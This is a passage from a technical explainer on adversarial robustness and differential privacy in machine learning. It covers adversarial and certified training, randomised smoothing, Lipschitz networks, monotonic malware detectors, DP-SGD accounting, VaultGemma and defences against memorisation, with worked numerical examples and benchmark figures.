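That result still led RobustBench in April 2026. MeanSparse, which adds a component to the finished model, had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that estimates gradients through the added component reduced this to 73.10%, just below the original model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same leader. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) took 98 models for this benchmark from RobustBench, all dating from 2018 to 2024. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leader is a 2023 model with 42.66%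 robust accuracy.

The amount of computation required is one obstacle. The best model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on the attacked images would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. This extrapolates over more than eight orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but it suggests that gaining a few more points of accuracy will take much more computation unless algorithms or network designs improve.

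Their formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect generated images. To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made the picture look like something else. In 39% of these, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the model.

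If people can recognise all the images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Three viewers from one research team are weak evidence for a precise figure. But a few clear examples are enough to show that, at r = 8/255, an attacker can sometimes alter a small picture of a horse so that it no longer looks like a horse. For such an image, the policy requires an answer that most people would call wrong. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49%. The attacks used in training can also create invalid images, which teach the network wrong labels.

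### Larger photographs and changes without a radius

Researchers usually set a smaller radius for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A 50-layer network trained with Wong and colleagues' one-step method reached 43.43% robust accuracy at r = 2/255 and 30.18% at r = 4/255.

Many changes to a photograph don't fit within any small radius. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on some of these, including coloured geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, blur and artistic renderings. The models had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Several, such as CLIP and SigLIP, were vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a change causes the model to misclassify,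 and its average across models followed

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images).

This gives about 36% for the smallest training set and 23% for the largest. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a larger reduction, of 13.4 points. The two effects overlap in these figures because the larger models also tended to have more training data.

Most CLIP models were less robust than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, and Zimmerli and colleagues suggest this is because image-text pairs from the web are of poor quality. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. SigLIP models were nearly as robust but used about 155 times as much data. None of these attacks used the model's weights or gradients, so the low success rates are weak evidence of how DINOv2-G would fare against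 PGD.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tried adversarial training against the geometric patterns. They fine-tuned three 50-layer networks on ImageNet with patterns laid over half of the pictures. The networks became robust to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people shown patterned pictures picked the right class out of ten more than 93% of the time, even at the highest opacity.

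## Training for provable resistance to manipulated inputs

The attacks used in adversarial training can miss the worst input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten 8 that a small network classified correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random starts. An exhaustive search found another version within the same radius that the network classified as a 2. Certified training avoids this problem by training the network on an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the radius can cause.

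### Carrying a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for every number in the network that covers all inputs within r. It stores each range as a centre and a half-width, which is r for every input value. For a layer with weights W and offsets b,

new centre = W × old centre + b

new half-width = |W| × old half-width,

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and IBP does the same to both ends of each range.

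Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.2) and r = 0.1. Unit A computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.6, so its interval has a centre of 0.2 and a half-width of (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3. Unit B computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.4, so its interval has a centre of 0.3 and a half-width of 0.2. After the ReLU, A lies between 0 and 0.5 and B between 0.1 and 0.5. The final score is A − B + 0.4, and a positive score means the prediction is correct. The unaltered input scores 0.3. The lowest score these intervals allow is −0.1, when A is 0 and B is 0.5, so IBP can't certify the prediction.

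The prediction is still safe. B reaches 0.5 only at the input (0.6, 0.3), where A is 0.3 rather than 0. The lowest score an attacker can cause is 0.05, at (0.45, 0.3). IBP fails to prove this because it treats A and B as if they could vary independently.

Training can make the network fit the bound better. Gowal and colleagues minimise

κ × loss on the clean output + (1 − κ) × loss on the worst corner,

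where κ sets the balance. With more than two classes, the worst corner has the right class at its lowest score and every other class at its highest. In the example, the two losses are 0.55 and 0.74, so κ = 0.5 gives 0.65. An update can lower the second loss by shrinking weights that widen the box without helping to separate the classes. Training starts with κ = 1 and r = 0 and changes both gradually, because imposing the full bound at once makes it unstable.

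Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255 (L∞), Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0%.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Some methods calculate tighter bounds than IBP and certify more predictions of an ordinarily trained network, but *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that IBP often works better for training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) cites the explanation that tighter bounds produce a loss full of jumps and sharp bends, which gradient descent handles badly.

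In CROWN, one of the tighter methods, a tiny change in the weights can change the bound abruptly. CROWN encloses each ReLU between straight lines. If a unit's input ranges from −1.01 to 1, the lower line is flat at zero. If the range is −0.99 to 1, the lower line is y = x, which goes down to −0.99. The bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) change without such jumps.

IBP has the opposite weakness. Its bounds are so pessimistic that the network gives up a lot of accuracy to satisfy them. Newer methods soften them with attacks:

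- SABR, from *Certified Training* (2022), uses PGD to find a harmful input and runs IBP only on a small box around it, inside the original one.
- MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimises (1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × IBP loss. In the small example, an attack that finds the true worst input has a loss of 0.67, so τ = 0.5 gives a total of 0.71.

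Neither training loss is a valid upper bound any more. After training, an exact verifier attempts the proof by dividing the problem into cases until it has resolved each one or run out of time.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same seven-layer network and careful tuning.

| Training method | r (L∞) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
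|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% | 35.34% | 36.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

Mixing attacks into training helps a great deal at the small radius. At the larger one, it improves clean accuracy but hardly changes certified accuracy. *Certified Training* had claimed that SABR was strictly better than earlier methods on all the usual benchmarks, but much of the claimed advantage came from comparing it with poorly tuned versions of IBP.

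Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached a similar conclusion after tuning each method for many balances of clean and certified accuracy. At r = 8/255 they found only marginal improvements since the first IBP work. They also point out that researchers, including Mao and colleagues, commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method did worse, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat optimistic.

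*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the fixed labels in the attack term of a mixed loss with the probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean image. The paper reports the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over a network's predictions on noisy copies of an input. It can certify much larger networks because it needs only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, usually in training as well as in the vote.

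If the winning class has probability p on a noisy copy, no change with an L2 size below

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula works because averaging over noise removes sharp changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) restates the underlying result that moving the image by a distance d changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, whatever the network. Here Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28 and has to fall to 0 before "cat" loses its majority, so the image must move a distance of at least 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64.

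The operator doesn't know p and has to estimate a cautious lower limit for it from the votes. Suppose the operator accepts a 0.1% chance of error. If 100 copies all vote "cat", p could still be as low as 93.3%, so the largest radius the operator can certify is 0.75. With 100,000 unanimous votes, it is 1.91. Certifying a large radius therefore takes a huge number of runs per image. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

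More noise also enlarges the radius for a given p, but it hides details the network needs. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence worked on that dataset.

Gaussian noise works well for certifying robustness to L2-bounded changes but poorly for L∞-bounded ones. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the change has an L2 size of 1.74. To certify robustness to a change of that size with σ = 0.5, the winning class would need a probability of 99.975% under the noise. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same L∞ limit allows a change with an L2 size of 12.2, which is too large to certify with any noise that leaves the picture recognisable. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify regions of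 other shapes, and negative results that suggest smoothed models face an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Networks built to change slowly

A network has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never move more than L times as far as its input. When L is known, one run of the network is enough for an L2 certificate:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2).

The √2 is there because an attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. If L = 1 and the scores are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28.

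Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this product is so large that the certificates are useless. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network gave the right class a lead of 10.2, but the lead disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

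To keep L at 1, designers often use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. Some methods penalize weights that stray from this form, though a penalty alone doesn't guarantee orthogonality. Others use a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or move from one orthogonal matrix to another at each update. Training also needs a loss that rewards a wide gap between the top two scores, since otherwise the certificates are correct but close to zero.

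In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made this approach work at a much larger scale. Each training step moves the network's weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, and shifts of the image features replace convolutions, which take a lot of computation to constrain. On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters, trained partly on generated images, had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The best earlier network in their comparison had 87.2% clean accuracy and 54.5% certified accuracy at 108/255.

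ImageNet remains much harder. A version with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, where an earlier Lipschitz network certified 14.2%. Attention, the central component of most language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) certified at comparable radii.

A certificate also depends on the program that calculates it. Some certifiers estimate L with a procedure that approaches the true value from below. If they stop at 1.0 when the true value is 1.25, every radius they report is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which researchers exploited flaws in a published certifier. The certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST images, even though attacks within the stated radius succeeded on the great majority of them. Rounding errors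 are a related concern for LipNeXt, whose low-precision arithmetic could push L slightly above 1.

### A guarantee or a higher score

*LiST* (2026) describes the bounds from certificates and attacks as complementary. Together, they place the true robust accuracy at r = 2/255 between 64.4% and 67.7% for the MTL-IBP network and between 0% and 72.4% for the PGD network. Mao and colleagues recorded the PGD network's certified accuracy as roughly zero because the verifier ran out of time on each of the first ten images, so the 0% doesn't mean that attacks succeed.

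At this radius, choosing the certified network sacrifices about 10 points of clean accuracy and 5 points of accuracy under attack. That seems a reasonable tradeoff if a single undiscovered attack would be very damaging. At r = 8/255 the loss is much larger. The best networks in the table certify about 35% of images, while the record for accuracy under attack, set by Bartoldson and colleagues with a far larger network, is 73.71%.

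If the example policy required certificates instead of adaptive attacks as evidence of 60% robust accuracy at r = 8/255, all of these networks would fall far short of 60%. The owner would have to accept certified accuracy of about 35% or reduce r to 2/255, where MTL-IBP meets the 60% requirement.

LipNeXt is another option at small radii. Its 55.8% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255 also holds for L∞ attacks of up to 1.9/255, because changing every colour value by that much gives an L2 size below 108/255. This is lower than MTL-IBP's 64.4% at nearly the same radius, but LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 14 points higher. The comparison is rough because LipNeXt is much larger and was trained on extra images.

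Unlike an average score, certificates let an operator act automatically on predictions with a large enough certificate and send the others to a person. This requires computing certificates quickly. A Lipschitz network produces one with each prediction. Smoothing may take 100,000 runs, and Mao and colleagues let their verifier spend up to 1,000 seconds on an image.

### Rules on features

For malware, a policy can replace the radius with a rule that added content must not make a program look less suspicious:

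score(x′) ≥ score(x) whenever every feature of x′ is at least as large as in x.

A classifier with this property is monotonic. It resists additions of any size, for every program, including ones unlike anything in the training data.

The two-word spam filter breaks the rule because "meeting" has a weight of −1.0. To make the filter obey it, the trainer must keep every weight at zero or above, so "meeting" gets a weight of 0. A message with "prize" twice then scores 3.0 however many times the spammer adds "meeting". But the filter can no longer count any word as evidence that a message is harmless, so a legitimate message with "prize" once and "meeting" three times, which used to score −1.5, now scores 1.5 and goes to the spam folder.

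In 2018, Incer and co-authors used more than a million programs from VirusTotal to measure how much requiring a classifier to be monotonic reduces malware detection. Their monotonic classifier detected 62% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate, a detection rate about 13% lower than that of an unrestricted classifier.

The features must also never decrease when an attacker adds code. A count of suspicious instructions meets this requirement, but their share of all instructions doesn't, because adding other instructions lowers it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that histograms, a common feature type, usually don't meet it either. The paper also proves that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotone classifier applied to suitably transformed features, and proposes learning the transformation and the classifier together. *More Is Never Less* (2026) continues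 the work on monotone learning against attacks that add content.

Monotonicity doesn't cover deletions. Someone who encrypts part of a program may hide a suspicious instruction from the detector, which lowers a feature. In 2020, Chen and co-authors trained a classifier for malicious PDF files by minimising a bound on the worst loss an attacker could cause by inserting or deleting whole branches of a file's internal structure. Its certified accuracy averaged 92.27% over three such robustness properties. Its ordinary accuracy was still 99.74%, but its false-positive rate was 0.56%, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary classifiers. A scanner that checks a million harmless files a day would raise 5,600 false alarms at that rate, instead of fewer than 1,000.

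*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen et al., 2021) extends the approach to properties that must hold for every possible input. One property, stability, limits how far the score can move when an attacker changes a single feature by any amount. Training alternates between a "booster", which adds decision rules to make the classifier more accurate, and a "fixer", which searches for an input that violates a property, adjusts the classifier to remove the violation, and repeats until a verifier finds none. For a detector of Twitter spam accounts, enforcing five properties at once reduced the true-positive rate by 5.4% and raised the false-positive rate by 0.1%, compared with a standard model that satisfied none of them.

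## Training with differential privacy

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD, which makes a model differentially private by adding noise to every update during training. It is still the standard method. An engineer could instead train the model as usual and add noise to the final weights, but nobody can calculate precisely how one record affects the weights of a neural network. The noise would therefore have to allow for the worst case, and that much would ruin the model.

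### One step of DP-SGD

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a random batch by including each of the N training examples with probability q, independently of the others. On average the batch has L = q × N examples.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length (its L2 size) is more than a limit C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
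5. Divide by L and update the weights with the result, as in ordinary training.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop before the total exceeds the policy's ε and δ.

Suppose a model has two weights, the batch has 100 examples, C = 1 and σ = 4. One example's gradient is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping divides it by 5 and gives (0.6, 0.8). Another is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays as it is. If the clipped gradients add up to (20, −10) and the random noise is (3.1, −2.4), the noisy sum is (23.1, −12.4) and the average is (0.231, −0.124). A step size of 0.5 then lowers the first weight by about 0.12 and raises the second by about 0.06.

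Without the example whose gradient is (3, 4), the sum before noise would have been (19.4, −10.8). Noise of this size could easily turn either sum into (23.1, −12.4). By the formula for the Gaussian distribution, that result is only 1.03 times as likely with the example as without it, so someone who saw the update would learn almost nothing about whether the example was there. Clipping is necessary because no fixed amount of noise can hide a gradient of unlimited length.

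Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. If C is too low, the clipped average can point in a very different direction from the true average, and unusual examples lose the most influence. If C is too high, there is too much noise, because the noise grows with C. Step 2 is computationally demanding because it needs a gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training computes only the batch's average gradient. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists this among the method's main drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to C, σ, the batch size and the step size.

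### Adding up the privacy cost

The running total in step 6 comes from a privacy accountant, a procedure that calculates ε and δ for all of training. The privacy loss of a single result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with a record to its probability without that record. In the worked example, the loss was ln 1.03, or about 0.03. Different noise could have made it negative, which would have been slight evidence that the record was absent. Over thousands of steps, many of these small losses cancel out, so adding up the worst case for every step greatly overestimates the total.

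Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant keeps track of the average of e^(λ × privacy loss) for several values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add up from step to step, and for each step the logarithm is at most about

q² × λ(λ + 1) / ((1 − q) × σ²).

With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and λ = 13, this is 0.00115 per step, or 11.5 after 10,000 steps. The accountant converts the total using δ = e^(total − λε). For δ = 0.00001, this gives 13ε = 11.5 + 11.5, so ε is about 1.77. Calculating the averages numerically instead of using the simple bound lowers ε to 1.26. The best general theorem available before 2016 gave ε = 9.34 for the same training run.

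Four times as many steps raise ε only to 2.55, because the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

### Ordinary components that break the guarantee

An accountant calculates the privacy loss from q, σ and the number of steps, not from the data or the model. Its result is therefore wrong if the training did anything those numbers don't describe.

Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, is incompatible with DP-SGD because it makes each example's gradient depend on the other examples in the batch. It rescales each example's values using the average and spread of the whole batch. If three examples have the values 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2, and adding a fourth with the value 94 raises it to 25, which changes the rescaled values of the first three. With a clipping limit of C = 1, removing one example from a batch of 100 could change each of the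 other 99 clipped gradients by up to 2. Including the loss of the removed example's own gradient, the sum could change by as much as 199, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change of 1. Trainers can instead use a method that normalises each example separately.

A subtler problem is that the proof assumes the trainer decides independently, at each step, whether to include each example, but most training software shuffles the data and splits it into batches of equal size. Each example then appears exactly once per pass, so an attacker who can rule out all the other batches knows which batch contains it. Abadi and colleagues also shuffled, for efficiency, but calculated ε as if they had sampled each example independently.

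Tuning also uses up the privacy budget. A trainer who tries 20 settings on the private data and publishes the best model has let the data influence that choice. Adding up ε over 20 runs at ε = 1.26 each gives about 25. Other accounting methods can give a smaller total, but the choice still has to be counted. Preprocessing that learns from the private data counts toward the total too. When Abadi and colleagues compressed their digit images with such a method, they added noise to the calculation and included its privacy loss. Strictly, the median used to set C needs the same treatment. Privacy audits, which attack a trained model to check its stated ε, can catch some of these mistakes.

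The example policy's privacy line requires ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 on CIFAR-10. At those values, Abadi and colleagues' network classified 67% of test images correctly, compared with about 80% for a similar network trained without differential privacy. At ε = 8, it reached 73%. The researchers had trained the network's early layers on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public data.

### Larger batches, smaller models

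One example can change the sum of gradients by at most C, whatever the batch size. The same amount of noise therefore hides its contribution in a larger batch, and dividing by more examples makes the noise in the average smaller. In the worked example, that noise has a standard deviation of 4/100, or 0.04, and with 1,000 examples it would be 0.004. But each example would then be used ten times as often, which weakens the privacy guarantee of each step. Beyond a certain batch size, the trainer has to raise σ nearly as fast as the batch grows, so larger batches no longer help.

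Large batches also take more computing, which leaves less for the model. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, studied how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. They trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences. They assumed that, for a given model and number of steps, the loss depends only on the noise in the average gradient, whatever combination of σ and batch size produces it. They could then predict results for much larger batches by using an accountant to calculate the noise each one would need.

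Researchers have found that private models should be far smaller than ordinary ones. With a training budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, whereas the usual formulas recommend about 10 billion. Ordinary training uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while private training with ε between 1 and 10 usually works well with 1,000 to 100,000.

McKenna and colleagues compared three ways to train a model using 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people, each contributing one sequence. The first used 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, which is close to what a trainer would choose without differential privacy, and it did very badly at most values of ε. The second used 41 million parameters and batches of 15,879, and the third used 4.5 million parameters and batches of 283,061. Settings chosen using the scaling laws matched the best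 of the three with a fifth of the computation.

Extra computing eventually stops lowering the loss. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters, and only more data or a larger ε can lower it further. McKenna and colleagues estimate that efficiently training a model with a billion parameters could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

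### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. That is about 53 trillion token positions, or 53,000 per parameter. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, so training used each sequence about four times on average.

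The noise multiplier was 0.614. Averaged over half a million sequences, the noise in each weight's gradient was about a millionth of the clipping limit. So little noise can satisfy ε = 2 only because the batches were random, and a given sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one of them. If an attacker knew which four batches a sequence would have been in and saw those updates, the attacker could identify up to 82% of training sequences with 1% false positives, according to the Gaussian formula. The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't know which batches these were, and limits the share identified to 7.4% at the same false positive rate.

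A blog post also called *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) recounts that the model's developers first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to the random sampling that the proof requires. Random batches vary in size, while the chips work best with a fixed size. Each of the 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times per update, so there was room for 524,288 sequences. Batch size had a standard deviation of only about 720, so the batches practically always fitted, and padding filled the empty places. The software would have cut down any batch that was too large, which the accounting allows for.

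The guarantee doesn't cover some parts of the process. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is the one Google uses for its other models and was not private. The VaultGemma Team also ran many smaller training runs to fit their own version of the scaling laws, which predicted the final loss to within 1%. They don't say whether those runs used the same data or whether ε includes them.

The table gives some of VaultGemma's test scores, along with those of two models trained without privacy.

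| Test | VaultGemma, 1B parameters | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. That's roughly fair, although GPT-2, from 2019, scored higher on three of the six tests run on both models. Privacy probably accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and data.

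Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared VaultGemma with a version of Gemma 2 that was trained on the same mixture of data but has twice as many parameters. They had the models write encyclopaedia articles and checked the claims automatically. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.3% for Gemma 2. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles on these topics didn't exist when it was trained.

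To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma Team took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They also counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

A year later, VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly available language model pretrained this way. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first with a billion parameters, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their example of private pretraining in September 2026.

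### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence often doesn't match what a person would recognise as their own data. Someone who wrote one long blog post contributed several sequences, and someone who wrote a hundred posts contributed hundreds.

Repeated text weakens the protection further. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the accounting treats identical sequences as separate units. Seven copies of a sequence therefore raise ε from 2 to 14, which raises the limit on the change in probability from a factor of 7.4 to a factor of about 1.2 million.

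Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, VaultGemma's answers are statistically similar to those of a model that was never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, VaultGemma can generally provide it. Developers want this for facts such as the capital of France, but it also applies to a home address that someone has posted on hundreds of pages.

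Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact has to appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. The experiment was small, with five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds can't apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2 with far larger batches.

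Sinha and McKenna recommend making the person the unit of privacy when it's clear which person each record belongs to. A company training on its customers' messages could do this by clipping each customer's total contribution. Text from the web rarely identifies its author reliably. There are also fewer people than sequences, so the same ε would probably require more noise relative to the data.

### Fine-tuning a public model

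It takes less compute to start with a model pretrained without differential privacy and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on sensitive data. The model has already learned the language, so it only has to learn the task from the private data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* applies this to a model that completes programmers' code. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presents the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to do the same with their own data.

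Tramèr and co-authors objected in 2024 to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was differentially private. The guarantee doesn't cover pretraining data from the web, which can contain personal information that the model has already memorised. Private fine-tuning doesn't erase this information, and anyone who has the weights can try to extract it. The VaultGemma Team give this as a reason for pretraining privately.

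The objection is right about the label, but it doesn't invalidate the method. A hospital whose policy protects its patients' notes can truthfully say that the fine-tuned model protects them, as long as the notes weren't already in the pretraining data and the hospital doesn't extend the claim to everyone whose text was. Ramesh and colleagues avoided overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data is public and ends in 2020, on Wikipedia articles written later.

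Their results suggest that private fine-tuning is better for teaching a model a task than for teaching it facts. On AI topics that were mostly too recent to be in GPT-J's pretraining data, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with DP-SGD gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at the stricter setting the model learned nothing measurable about the new topics, though it kept its knowledge from pretraining.

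### Teachers that vote

PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, gets differential privacy from a noisy vote instead of noisy gradients. Like Deep Partition Aggregation, it splits the private data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on a label for each unlabeled public image. The trainer adds random noise to the vote counts and gives the image the label with the highest noisy count. The trainer then trains a student model on the public images and these labels, and releases only the student.

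Suppose 250 teachers vote on an image, with 140 for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 50 for other classes, and the trainer adds noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each count. A private record can change only one vote, and the noise makes that change hard to detect, but it would put "dog" ahead of "cat" only about once in 400 tries. PATE works best when the teachers agree, because the result of a vote of 100 to 98 would be almost random.

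Every label weakens the privacy guarantee, so the trainer can ask for only a limited number. After that, the student can answer any number of questions without weakening it further, because the student never sees the private data. The teachers can use any training method, including batch normalisation. But PATE needs suitable public data, and each teacher learns from only a small part of the private data. PATE also suits classification much better than text generation, as does voting as a defence against poisoning.

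### Making memorisation less likely

Some methods reduce memorisation with less compute than DP-SGD, but offer no formal guarantee. The simplest is to remove duplicates from the training data. Each repeat of a passage gives the model another chance to lower its loss on it, so keeping one copy makes word-for-word reproduction less likely. Deduplication also saves compute and works well with DP-SGD, since it would have reduced the problem of repeated sequences in VaultGemma. But software that looks for exact copies misses the same address in a different layout, and a model can still memorise an unusual passage that appears once.

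The goldfish loss, which Hans and co-authors proposed in 2024, leaves some tokens out of the training loss. The model processes the whole passage but is not trained to predict, say, one token in every four. If it later generates the passage and gets one of those tokens wrong, the rest of the text tends to diverge from the original. A 50-token passage has about 12 such tokens. If the model predicts each one correctly half the time, it gets all 12 right about once in 4,000 attempts. If the text is predictable and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 28% of attempts.

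The choice of omitted tokens has to depend on the text, so that every copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the choice were random for each copy, the model would eventually learn all the tokens. Two copies with slightly different wording can still have different gaps, which lets the model learn from one copy the tokens omitted from the other. The model also learns the other three-quarters of the tokens, so its loss on a training passage can be low enough to reveal that the passage was in the data.

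### Why average-case tests flatter these defences

Developers usually support such methods by showing that attacks rarely succeed on average. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, describe an extreme case in which this average is misleading. A hypothetical program publishes whether one particular person's record is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. If the dataset is large, attacks on the program do hardly better than chance on average, yet that person has no privacy.

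Real models show a milder form of the same problem. A strong membership inference attack on CIFAR-10 models trained without defences identified about 4% of the training images at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 trained models to measure the risk to each image separately. At the same false-positive rate, the attack identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. A model can't get these right by learning general patterns, so it has to memorise them.

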